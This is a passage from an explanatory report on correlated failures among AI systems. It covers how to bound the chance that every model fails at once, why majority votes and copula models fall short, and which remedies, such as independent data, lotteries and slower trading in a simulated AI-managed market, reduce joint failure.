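Zinner ran an experiment of this kind, comparing shared with separate wrong evidence. An older group of models showed signs of a modest effect. The newer group answered only 100 questions, and the results were too imprecise to rule out no effect. In a separate, deliberately harsh test, severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as frequent, with a margin of error from 3.4 to 5.9. Zinner doesn't claim that such conflicts are common in practice.

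### What an outsider can't measure

Anyone can test public models on public questions, but rival firms rarely use those models unaltered. Each firm adds its own instructions, data and cut-off scores, any of which could make its errors more or less like its rivals'. An outsider who finds a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of two base models therefore doesn't know the correlation between the errors of two lenders that use them.

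Published accuracy figures don't show how often systems fail on the same cases. If two lenders each report an error rate of 5%, their joint failure rate could be anything from 0 to 5%, and only case-by-case results would narrow it down. Goel and colleagues ask developers to publish each model's answer to every benchmark question alongside its score. That would help people compare models, but the most relevant cases involve real customers, whose records firms can't simply publish.

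Even a firm with complete records of its own decisions usually doesn't know which people it rejected later applied to a rival, or what the rival decided. The pymetrics study could follow applicants from one employer to another only because the same vendor screened them all. Rival vendors could in principle compare errors without pooling their clients' data, but they would first have to agree on which cases to compare and what counts as an error.

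## How to bound the chance that every system fails

Rival vendors that agreed to compare errors might prefer to do so in pairs, so that none has to show its results to the whole industry. These comparisons would give the joint failure rate of every pair, but not β for the whole group, which is what matters to someone who could be refused by every firm.

### What pairs of systems can't reveal

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, are each wrong half the time, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter of cases. Every pair then has an error correlation of 0. If all three fail independently, β, the chance that all of them are wrong, is 1/8. But *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives two other distributions with the same pairwise results, one with a β of 0 and one with a β of 1/4. We can construct both by letting A and B fail independently and making C's result depend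 on theirs.

| A and B | Share of cases | Wrong systems if C fails only when A and B differ | Wrong systems if C fails only when A and B match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| One right, one wrong | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 1/4 | 2 | 3 |

In both versions, C is wrong on half of all cases, and it fails together with A on a quarter of all cases and with B on a quarter. An auditor who tested the systems in pairs would therefore get the same numbers whether all three never fail together or do so on a quarter of cases. Latent correlations can't distinguish the two versions either, because they are calculated from the same pairwise results.

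Pairwise results still put an upper limit on β. It can't exceed the lowest failure rate of any single system or the lowest joint failure rate of any pair, because when every system fails, every pair fails too. The limit here is 1/4, and β reaches it in the last column of the table.

The rates at which pairs fail together sometimes set a lower limit on β as well. In the first section's example, three selectors each fail on 5% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and β could be anywhere from 0.25% to 2.6%. The upper end is the rate at which any given pair fails together, which is 2.625% before rounding. The lower end comes from the 5% of cases on which selector A fails. B also fails on 2.625 of those 5 percentage points, and C also fails on 2.625. These add up to 5.25, which is more than 5, so all three must fail together on at least 0.25% of cases.

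Adding a system can never raise β, so an upper limit for two systems also holds for any larger group that includes them. Results for groups of three can narrow the range further. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) searches all the joint distributions that fit the measured rates and reports the worst one. It applies this method to chains of AI agents in which every agent has to succeed, but the method also works for joint failures if one counts failures instead of successes. For one chain of four agents, adding results for every group of three narrowed the range of possible reliabilities by 86%.

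### Seventeen joint failures in 330 problems

An auditor who can run every system on the same cases can measure β directly instead of inferring it from pairs. Chen did this for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as many small models. The problems came from MATH-500, which has competition mathematics questions without answer options, and a program checked the answers. Of the 330 problems that every model attempted, all 67 models got the same 17 wrong. That gives a β of 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%.

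Chen's main interest is in how much a user can gain by combining models. A user might have a router send each question to one model, take a vote, or ask a cheap model first and a stronger one if the first seems unsure. All of these methods select one model's answer, so they must be wrong whenever every model is wrong. Their accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, which is 94.8% here. The best single model was right on 83.6% of the problems, so selection could add at most 11.2 percentage points. (This ceiling doesn't apply to a method that writes a new answer after reading the others.)

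In practice, users may get much less than the ceiling allows. On a separate mix of questions with 15 models, Chen's trained router was right 90.6% of the time. The best model alone was right 90.1% of the time, and the difference could easily be chance. When GPT-5-mini acted as the router, it picked the same model for every question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar gap. At least one of the 15 models it tested was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best model's 90.5%.

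β also depends heavily on how a question is asked. On multiple-choice science questions from a test called GPQA-Diamond, Chen found no joint failures among 52 models in 130 questions. But a large group will rarely all miss a multiple-choice question even if none of its members knows the answer. If 18 models guessed independently among four options, all of them would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time. Chen therefore removed the options and put the same questions to 18 models. They all failed on 10 of the 79 questions that could be fully graded, or 12.7%. Five AI judges did the grading, and the rate ranged from 3.8% under the most lenient rule for combining their verdicts to 24.1% under the strictest. Even the lowest figure suggests that an auditor shouldn't use a multiple-choice exam to estimate how often systems will fail together on open-ended work.

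In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, which is close to the joint failure rate for mathematics. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these joint errors, the judges wrongly labelled the item a contradiction, so a shared tendency to use that label probably explains many of them.

Some of the 17 joint failures on the mathematics problems may not be real, because the official answer could be wrong or the grading program could have failed to read a correct answer. Chen had already found and corrected a fault in an earlier grading program that lowered one model's measured accuracy by 26 points. For a later test, Chen kept only the 63 programming problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models failed on 5 of them, which suggests that joint failures aren't just caused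 by grading errors. Chen also left out models designed specifically for extended reasoning, which might solve some of the 17 mathematics problems.

### Why a fitted model can underestimate joint failure

One way to avoid counting rare joint failures is to fit a statistical model to the pairs. The usual tool is a copula, which combines the failure rates of individual systems into a joint distribution. A Gaussian copula extends the normally distributed scores behind latent correlation from two systems to a whole group. Each system's failure rate determines its threshold, and the latent correlations determine how the scores move together. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu use this approach for groups of language models in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026). Financial analysts have long used it to estimate how often many borrowers will default together.

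Chen fitted the simplest version to the mathematics results, with the same latent correlation of 0.78 between every pair of models. It predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of problems. A more detailed version, with a separate correlation for each pair, predicted 2.3%. All 67 actually failed on 5.2% of problems, about 2.5 times the first prediction, with a 90% interval for that ratio from 1.7 to 3.4.

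The correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results averaged only 0.53. Mistaking this average for the latent correlation gives a predicted β of 0.16%, which makes the observed rate look 32 times too high. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis, and correcting the calibration removes most of the apparent gap.

A β of 2.1% would mean about 7 joint failures in 330 problems, so the whole remaining discrepancy comes from about ten more. A few wrong official answers could explain much of it. Also, no real distribution could have all the pairwise correlations in the detailed version, so Chen had to adjust them. This lowered their average from 0.78 to 0.74, which probably made the predicted β too low.

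Still, there is a good reason to expect this kind of error. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a simple alternative to the Gaussian copula makes all N systems give the same result with probability ρ and otherwise makes them independent. If each fails at rate p, then

β = ρp + (1 − ρ)pᴺ.

With two systems, this is the same as the formula for β in the first section, but with more it differs sharply from a Gaussian copula that matches it for every pair of systems. The table compares the two for systems that each fail on 5% of cases with ρ = 0.5, which corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.82 in the copula.

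| Number of systems | β if they sometimes act as one | β under a Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.2% |

Under the Gaussian copula, each added system has some chance of succeeding where the rest have failed, so β keeps falling towards zero. Under the alternative, there are cases that no system can handle, so β never falls below 2.5%. Chen's data look more like the alternative in one respect, because the observed rate matched the fitted rate for pairs of models, but the gap between them grew steadily as Chen added models.

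More data won't correct a copula of the wrong shape. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this for systems that all have to succeed. In their example, three systems each succeed 60% of the time and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A Gaussian copula fitted to these numbers predicts that all three succeed 39.2% of the time, but the true rate could be as low as 33.0%. As the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around 39.2%, so if the true rate is 33.0%, the interval will eventually exclude it. An estimate of β can go wrong in the same way, without any warning.

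### From a ceiling on accuracy to a limit on risk

Chen uses the lower end of the confidence interval for β to decide whether combining models is worth the cost. If β is at least 3.0%, no selection method can be right more than 97.0% of the time, so none can beat the best single model by more than 13.4 points. If the expected benefit of a 13.4-point gain is less than the cost of running the extra models, the user can rule out combining them.

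A safety claim that the systems will seldom all fail must rest on the upper limit of the interval, because it has to show that β isn't too high. Chen's mathematics results only support a claim that β is below about 8.1%. It would be unsafe to quote the lower limit of 3.0%, or even the estimate of 5.2%, as the maximum for β.

The calculation is easiest when a test finds no joint failures at all. If the true rate is β, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − β)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the β for which this chance is 5%:

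(1 − β)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives β = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 130 cases without a joint failure, the upper limit is 2.3%. Chen gives 3% because a two-sided interval leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. To show that β is below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases if no joint failures occur, about 4,700 if one occurs, and about 6,300 if two occur.

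Assuming independence can hide how much testing is needed to establish a low joint failure rate. If three systems each fail on 5% of cases and their errors are independent, all three fail together on 0.0125%. A few hundred cases are enough to estimate each system's 5% rate reasonably well, and multiplying the rates requires no more testing. To establish the 0.0125% rate directly, the auditor would need about 24,000 cases with no joint failure.

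An auditor can also make the limit look better than it is by choosing which systems to report after seeing the results. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and one may have no joint failures by luck. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of error among all 45 pairs corrects for this but raises the required number of clean cases from about 3,000 to 6,800. The auditor can avoid this increase by naming the pair in advance.

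Running the same case repeatedly doesn't help much either. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed on seven runs, all for the same chemical. When the researchers treated every run as an independent test, they estimated that a majority vote of the three models would fail between 3.6% and 6.2% of the time. When they counted each chemical only once, the range was 4.8% to 40.7%. The 3,000 cases in the calculation above must also be separate cases, not 300 cases run ten times each.

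### When the limit no longer holds

The upper limit applies to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a group of systems fails together on 5% of hard cases and never on easy ones. If hard cases make up 2% of the test, β is 0.1%. If they make up 10% of the cases in real use, β is 0.5% there, although no system has changed. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore estimate failure rates separately for each kind of case, then weight them by how often each kind occurs in use. They can then update the estimate when the mix changes, as long as the test included every important kind of case.

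A larger change can make a guarantee fail completely. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. Each produced a set of possible labels, calibrated to contain the right one at a chosen rate. When Li applied them to traffic from a different dataset, the sets missed the right label every time in all 12 tests, even in a case where the classifier's top guess was right 78% of the time. Almost all the sets were empty, which would at least have alerted an operator to a problem, whereas a limit on β gives no such signal when it goes out of date.

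For this reason, Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to a specific mix of tasks, set of model versions and way of connecting the agents. If any of these changes, the certificate no longer applies. Ten rivals that each update their model once a month would need a new test about every three days, unless they coordinated their updates.

A rare common cause is harder to deal with, because it can be missing from a test that otherwise resembles real use. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated groups of AI reviewers that failed together less than 1% of the time under normal conditions. When a fault reached all the reviewers at once, the group's failure rate rose to between 82% and 99.6%. The researchers programmed the fault to do this, so the results can't be used to estimate how often it would happen, but they illustrate how much a test without the fault can miss. If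 such a fault affects 1% of real cases and the group fails on 90% of them, β is at least 0.9%, nine times the limit that 3,000 clean cases seemed to establish.

The number of days tested matters as much as the number of cases. Suppose a corrupted data feed affects every system on one day in a hundred. An auditor who runs all 3,000 cases in a single day has a 99% chance of missing it. To show with 95% confidence that such days are rarer than one in a hundred, the auditor needs about 300 days without one, however many cases run on each. Planting false inputs, as described in the last section, shows what happens when a known common cause occurs, but not how often it occurs or whether there are others.

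Engineers sometimes allow for causes they haven't observed by assuming that all the systems share a certain fraction of the strongest system's failures. Tunctürk and colleagues do this. If the strongest system fails on 1% of cases and the others share a tenth of those failures, then β, the chance that every system fails, is at least 0.1% however many systems there are. The tenth is an assumption, but stating it is better than silently assuming zero.

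Monitoring the average error correlation isn't a reliable way to detect joint failures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes AI judges whose average error correlation falls after calibration while wrong majorities become more common. Someone who monitored only the average would conclude that the judges had become more independent and miss the increase in wrong verdicts. It's safer to keep grading a random sample of cases and count the joint failures directly.

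### Why a majority vote stops improving

When one user combines many systems, the group can fail even if some of its members are right. Haifeng Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how much this limits a vote. (The study of network traffic is by a different Li, Zhenpeng Li.) They had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Each model judged each of 1,557 items four times, giving 174,384 votes.

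Among the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pairs from different families had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that didn't. These averages exclude pairs in which a model approved or rejected nearly everything, because the correlation can't be estimated for those pairs. The averages also include the effect of some items being hard for every model. When the same model voted several times, the median latent correlation was 1.00, so a majority vote of three runs was hardly better than a single run.

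The limit for a majority vote follows from the Gaussian copula with a single shared factor. Write p for each system's accuracy and r for the latent correlation. As with the bidders' errors in the auction example, system i's score has a shared part, W, and a private part, Xᵢ:

Zᵢ = √r W + √(1 − r) Xᵢ,

where W and every Xᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The system is right if Zᵢ is below Φ⁻¹(p), the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. On a case where W = w, each system is therefore right with probability

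Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √r w) / √(1 − r)).

With very many voters, the share who are right gets arbitrarily close to this probability. The majority is right if it is above one half, which happens when Φ⁻¹(p) is greater than √r w. The majority is therefore wrong whenever w is greater than Φ⁻¹(p)/√r, and the chance of that is

error of an unlimited majority = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√r).

At 80% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.842. With r = 0.6, dividing by √0.6 gives 1.087, so an unlimited number of voters would only reduce the error from 20% to 13.9%. Across the middle 90% of the latent correlations Li and Hai measured between families, the error with unlimited voters ranges from about 4% to 18%.

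This limit applies to majority voting but not to β, the chance that every voter is wrong. Under the same copula, β falls towards zero as the number of voters grows, so at least one voter in a large group almost always has the right answer, but the majority is still wrong on 14% of cases. The 14% could itself be wrong if the copula is the wrong shape, as Chen's results suggest it may be for large groups.

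Correlation also weakens stricter rules. Suppose five AI reviewers each approve 25% of faulty programs, and a company releases a program only if all five approve it. If their errors were independent, 0.1% of faulty programs would get through. Under a Gaussian copula with a latent correlation of 0.6, 5.4% would. When reviewers' errors are more correlated on faulty programs than on sound ones, unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence of quality than approval by all but one, because a shared blind spot tends to produce unanimity.

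Li and Hai tested whether a user can do better by accounting for correlation when choosing how many approvals to require. They used half the items to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations, chose the number of approvals that should minimise the loss, and tested that choice on the other half. The loss was the share of good items rejected plus a weighted share of bad items accepted, where the weight reflected how common bad items were and how serious it was to accept one.

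| How the user sets the number of approvals | Average loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best number if errors were independent | 52.50 |
| Best number given the estimated correlations | 50.77 |

Most of the improvement came from accounting for the costs and each model's error rates, which reduced the loss by 7.75. Including the correlations reduced it by another 1.73 (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33), a modest gain, though the two methods chose different numbers of approvals in 41% of cases. Correlations helped more with predicting losses than with choosing the number of approvals. The model that included them explained 97% of the variation in losses on the held-out items, compared with 84% for the one that assumed independence. But the held-out items came from the same four benchmarks, so the test doesn't show whether the chosen rules would still work on new kinds of cases.

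The program that combines the votes can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that adding agents cannot reduce the group's failure rate below that of the voting program. In their test, the vote was wrong on one run, while the best of the three models, GPT-5-mini, was never wrong. They calculate that if the voting program failed on 5% of cases, it would largely erase the vote's advantage over the second-best model.

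### Which limits apply to rivals

A limit on β applies to rival lenders if everyone approaches every lender and harm occurs only when all of them are wrong. The limit for majority voting and the advice on how many approvals to require don't apply, because rival lenders don't vote on an applicant. For wrongful refusals, the limit on β has to come from creditworthy applicants only. If someone can apply to just three of the ten lenders, β has to be the joint failure rate of those three.

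Chen's ceiling has an exact counterpart in lending. A creditworthy applicant who applies to every lender gets a loan with probability 1 − β, where β is the chance that all of them reject the applicant. This ceiling is easier to reach than a router's because the applicant doesn't have to select the correct lender in advance and needs only one approval.

When a single failure is enough to cause harm, the relevant number is the chance that at least one system fails, not β. That chance can't exceed the sum of the systems' failure rates, whatever the correlation. If ten lenders each approve 5% of fraudsters, at most 50% of fraudsters can get approval from at least one lender. Auditors can establish this limit without testing any two systems on the same cases, so it is practical for rivals who won't share data.

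Some harms occur when several systems fail, even if the others keep working. The network of ten payment firms, for example, can cope with two firms being down but not three. If each firm is down 5% of the time, the average number down at once is 0.5. Three or more can therefore be down at most 0.5/3, or 16.7%, of the time, because anything higher would push the average above 0.5. This upper limit is higher than both the 1.2% for independent firms and the 5% for identical ones, so a regulator who checked only those two cases could underestimate the risk. The worst case occurs when the firms always fail in groups of exactly three, which could happen if different sets of three firms depended on different suppliers.

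A bound on the chance that every system fails also goes out of date more easily when the systems belong to competitors than when one company combines several models. A lender, for example, usually doesn't know when a competitor replaces its model. In a market, the systems respond to one another's actions, so a joint failure rate measured on fixed cases may not hold once their trades start to move the price.

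## What reduces correlated failure, and at what cost

Lowering β requires changing whatever makes the systems fail together, and a remedy for one cause often does nothing about another.

Switching to another provider protects a firm against faults specific to the old one, such as a bad update. It protects less against the mistakes that models from different makers share, which Kim and colleagues found to be numerous. Different post-training could remove faults that tuning introduces, such as the larger age penalty that Bone and colleagues found in most of their models. They didn't test whether changing post-training would make competing models' errors less alike.

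Independent information can do more to reduce correlated failure. Suppose two employers buy the same score for an applicant, and each then holds its own interview, which is as accurate as the score but has an unrelated error. If each employer averages the score and the interview, the variance of its error halves, and the correlation between the two employers' errors falls from 1 to 0.5. Each employer gains even if it doesn't care about rejected applicants, because it makes better hires. If both employers used the same AI interviewer, the correlation would fall much less.

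### Several models from one dataset

Collecting separate data for each client is expensive, so Cohen and colleagues ask what a vendor can do with a single dataset. The simplest method is to split it and train each client's model on a different part. Suppose a model trained on all the data fails on 5% of cases, and a model trained on half of it fails on 7%. Two clients that share the first model fail together on 5% of cases. Two clients whose models were trained on different halves fail together on only about 0.5%, if no case is harder than any other. But at least one of them fails on 13.5% of cases, up from 5%, so splitting is a poor choice when one failure does as much harm as two.

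The vendor could instead train every model on all the data and vary only the seed, which sets the random choices made during training. This helps if the seed determines whether a model gets a case right, but not if the data do. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires a stable training method, one that usually gives the same answer on a case when the seed stays the same and the dataset changes. Write s for the chance that the answer changes between two datasets, and q for the chance that a single training run gets the case wrong. If q is below 1/2, then for a share of at least 1 − √s of possible datasets,

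chance that all k models are wrong on the case ≤ (2q + √s)ᵏ.

The 2q term comes from seeds that usually give the wrong answer. Each fails on more than half of datasets, so they make up at most 2q of all seeds. The √s term allows for seeds that don't give their usual answer on this dataset.

With q = 5%, s = 1% and three models, the limit is (0.1 + 0.1)³, or 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. The theorem gives no limit for the other 10%. Averaged over all datasets, it doesn't improve on the 5% limit that already applies because three models can't all fail more often than one does. Lowering s to 0.01% would reduce the theorem's limit to 0.13% and make it hold for at least 99% of datasets, but the data needed for stability grow roughly with 1/s² or faster. Three models trained on separate datasets need only three times as much data as one, and all three would fail on the case 0.0125%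 of the time. Cohen and colleagues recommend separate samples unless the vendor needs stability for another reason.

Retraining a model with new random seeds can't help a group that is missing from the data. A group that makes up one person in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from a random sample of 1,000 people. To reduce that chance to 1%, the vendor needs data on about 4,600 people.

Firms that adapt the same base model share a further source of error. Suppose training a base model is equally likely to give the models adapted from it a 1% or a 19% chance of misjudging a certain applicant. Two firms would then both misjudge the applicant 1% of the time if their base models were trained separately, but 1.8% of the time if they used the same one.

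### Randomised choices

Selectors can also vary their decisions without changing their models. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* for weighted lotteries, in which people with stronger claims to a job interview or a medical treatment have better chances of getting it. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a slightly stronger claim doesn't cancel a weaker one. If two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of surviving with it are 51% and 49%, fairness on this view requires giving the second patient some chance of getting the kidney. The paper also argues that predictions are uncertain, and that fixed cutoffs can make many selectors repeat the same mistake about the same person.

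The usual objection is that a lottery reduces accuracy. In the kidney example, always choosing the stronger patient gives the recipient a 51% chance of survival, and a lottery weighted by survival chances gives 50%. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly, for instance if a patient with a 1% chance of survival wins against one with a 99% chance. The lottery again lowers expected survival by only one percentage point, because the weaker patient seldom wins. But when that patient does win, someone who would almost certainly have lived goes without the kidney. The drop is much larger between these extremes. With chances of 75% and 25%, expected survival falls from 75% to 62.5%.

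Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery. An employer who can interview a quarter of applicants would interview the top eighth and fill the remaining places by lottery from the next quarter. In simulations with normally distributed claims, this lowered selectors' accuracy by about 2% and reduced systemic exclusion by more than 20% when there were at least three selectors. They also tested the partial lottery on Swiss records, where the aim was to direct help to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for a year. It lowered accuracy by only 0.8%, though even without a lottery just 63.3% of the people selected stayed unemployed that long.

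Another version uses disagreement between models to decide who enters the lottery. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on random halves of the Swiss data and gave places to everyone all 11 selected. They allocated the rest by lottery, weighted by how many models had selected each person. With random forests, this put 32% of places into the lottery and lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 64.1%. But someone all 11 models wrongly reject still gets no chance, so this version can't correct errors that every model makes because of gaps in the data.

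Employers can use a lottery and keep a shared ranking, and Hedden and Raghavan suggest that randomisation could give a monoculture some of the benefits of diversity. But each employer must hold its own draw. If ten employers each give a borderline applicant an even chance, all ten reject that applicant about 0.1% of the time, compared with 50% if their vendor holds one draw for all of them.

People may resent a lottery even when it is fair. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites research in which end users strongly disliked randomised or deliberately arbitrary automated decisions. Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant's case should be judged separately.

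### A simulation of AI-managed wealth

When many systems sell at once, a remedy can change how they sell without changing their assessments. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents manage money for individual clients. The market has 20 American shares, with underlying returns taken from real data for 1990–2022. Each agent assesses every share, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades.

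An agent's view combines an opinion shared by all AI providers, one specific to its own provider, an element specific to the client, and an expectation that recent trends will continue. Two automatic rules limit risk. Half the agents have a volatility target, which cuts their holdings when recent price swings exceed a set level, and 30% have a drawdown rule, which halves their holdings when the client's portfolio falls more than 15% below its peak. A share's price moves in proportion to the square root of the agents' orders that the market hasn't yet absorbed, so four times as much selling lowers the price twice as far.

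Kohli set the providers' market shares to match chatbot use in September 2026, when the largest provider had 80.5%. Two random clients then have the same provider 66% of the time. Kohli set the correlation between different providers' opinions at 0.48, based on Ross and colleagues' small panel of models, and assumed that 40% of the variation in views is specific to the client. Leaving out the trend element, the correlation between two clients' views averages

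0.6 × (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.48) = 0.49.

The effective number of agents is therefore about 2, no matter how many clients there are. Even an unlimited number of small providers would raise it only to 3.5.

The automatic rules can also cause sales that trigger more sales. If a 1% fall triggers sales that lower prices by another κ%, and each further fall has a proportional effect, the total fall is 1/(1 − κ)%, the same sum as in Meng and Chen's model. A κ of 0.2 turns a 1% fall into 1.25%, and a κ of 0.8 turns it into 5%. κ rises with the agents' share of the market, the fraction of them that follow the rule, how strongly they react and how much each sale moves the price.

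In the full simulation, this feedback was weak. Square-root impact limits it, because each additional sale moves the price less than the one before. Kohli also tried a harsher version, with price moves proportional to orders, risk rules for every agent and 20% of the market under AI management. The estimated κ reached only 0.06, which would add about 6% to a fall. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from agents selling on the same signal rather than reacting to one another's sales.

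Kohli's main measure is how far the agents' trades push down the whole index in the worst 1% of five-day periods. In those periods, the fall was at least 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. At each level of adoption, this threshold was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with robo-advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates.

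### Why shared opinions didn't sink the index

Concentrating clients on fewer providers didn't make the fall in the index larger. An agent that likes one share usually sells others to buy it, so agents with the same opinions crowd into the same shares without leaving the market. The index falls when agents cut their holdings of everything, and the risk rules make them do this regardless of their opinions.

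Crowding can even reduce a fall in the index. Suppose agents sell one unit of each of two shares, and each price moves by the square root of its net unabsorbed orders. If there are no other orders, both prices fall by 1. If the agents had already bought four units of one share and sold four of the other, those trades would have moved the prices by +2 and −2. The same sales would then take them to +1.73 and −2.24, an average fall of only 0.25. This effect depends on the square-root rule. When Kohli made price moves proportional to orders, concentration had no clear effect on the index in either direction.

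The simulation only weakly supports Kohli's conclusion that concentration drives crowding. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced the largest price moves of single shares relative to the index by only 1% (±3) in the baseline and 5% (±3) when agents acted more forcefully on their opinions. Making the agents more forceful had a larger effect, increasing these moves from 3.3% to 4.5%.

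Market concentration mattered more when false information reached only one provider's agents. The false information lowered the index by up to 1.05% when that provider was dominant, compared with 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached every provider's agents, the index fell by 1.2–1.3% however the market was divided.

### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested each remedy with AI agents managing 5% of the market. Each test compared results with and without the remedy, using the same underlying returns, clients and opinions. The ranges are 95% intervals.

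| Remedy | Change in the worst index falls | Change in clients' risk-adjusted return (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 | +0.03 ± 0.22 |
| More personal opinions | +6% ± 3 | +0.41 ± 0.13 |
| Heavy random noise in opinions | +12% ± 4 | −2.26 ± 0.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +0.40 ± 0.13 |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% ± 6 | −0.02 ± 0.28 |
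| Cap on agents' combined trading | −35% ± 4 | 0.00 ± 0.21 |
| Slower trades, varied settings and cap together | −63% ± 4 | +0.36 ± 0.34 |

Adding noise to opinions made agents trade about ten times as much, which cost their clients money and gave the market more orders to absorb. Slower trading saved clients money because smaller orders move prices less. The cap took effect on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with slower trading and varied settings.

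The best remedy depended on the risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings reduced the worst falls by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. Those agents mostly respond to real swings in the market, which slower trading can't remove. When every agent had a drawdown rule, slower trading reduced the worst falls by 34%. Varying the settings made no clear difference because clients' portfolios already differed enough for the rule to take effect at different times.

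Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 (±2.6) with the three remedies combined. In the 2008 replay, they made the crash 1.5 percentage points shallower because they sold early and bought back before prices reached the bottom.

### Measuring correlation without pooling client data

A supervisor would need to know how closely clients of different platforms trade together, but the platforms can't share their clients' records. Kohli proposes that each platform rescale every client's net trade to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then add up the results. Let S be the total for all N clients. If they trade independently, S² averages N, because most purchases and sales cancel out. If they all trade alike, it averages N². In general,

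average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the average correlation between two clients' trades. The effective number of agents is N² divided by the average of S². With 1,000 clients and ρ = 0.5, S would typically be about 700 in size, compared with about 32 if they traded independently.

The platforms can calculate S with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the total but not any platform's contribution. Random noise added to the total then hides whether any particular client is included. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise changed the estimated effective number by a median of 0.2%. A daily trading cap needs an accurate figure every day, and the same noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days. With 10 million clients, the noise caused no extra triggers.

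The method measures how similarly clients trade, so it cannot distinguish clients who all sell for a good reason from clients whose agents have all misread the news. Like any average over pairs, the estimate also does not determine β.

Some of the simulation's results follow from its design. Every agent measures volatility in the same way and has a target set by the same formula, so varying the targets was likely to help. The agents follow fixed rules and aren't language models. The simulation leaves out investors who would look for bargains when the agents sell, or who would sell first because they expect the agents to. Chance also matters, since apparently identical baseline settings gave a worst-case fall of 1.4% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another. The combined remedies still reduced the falls by 59–70% under all 14 alternative assumptions Kohli tried, but their effect on clients'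 returns was never distinguishable from zero in those runs. Kohli notes that there isn't yet enough data on real AI-managed trading to test the model.

### Who pays, and who would choose to

| Remedy | Cause it can address | Who pays | Would one competitor choose it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different provider | Faults of one maker | The firm that switches | If it gains by being right when rivals are wrong |
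| Different post-training | Faults from tuning | The developer | If customers notice the fault |
| Independent information | False or missing inputs | The firm that collects it | Often, because its own decisions improve |
| Randomised choices | Repeated mistakes near a cutoff | The selector, and people just above the cutoff | Seldom |
| Slower or smaller trades | Simultaneous selling | Anyone still waiting to sell as prices fall | Perhaps in calm markets, but less so in a crash |
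| Market-wide halt | Rapid falls from any cause | Everyone who needs to trade | No single firm can impose one |

A firm that gives up the most accurate ranking to differ from its rivals usually makes worse decisions, which is why firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model converge on a shared ranking. A lottery usually worsens an employer's decisions too, while most of the benefit goes to applicants whom other employers would also have rejected. The employer gains only if the lottery reveals good workers whom the ranking had missed.

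Slower trading appears to cost little in Kohli's results because every agent slows down together. But if a platform's rivals spread their sales over five days, it can sell at once and avoid most of the fall, as an investor can by leaving a fund before the others. Kohli didn't test whether one platform would gain by doing this, so the saving of 0.40 points a year doesn't show that platforms would slow down voluntarily. Varied risk settings are easier to adopt, since a platform can vary them among its own clients at little cost to their average return. But if only one small platform does so, the market hardly changes.

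### What is in force and what is proposed

All US stock exchanges already halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, whether or not AI caused the fall. The halt limits a crash but doesn't make the AI systems any less alike, and smaller falls don't trigger it.

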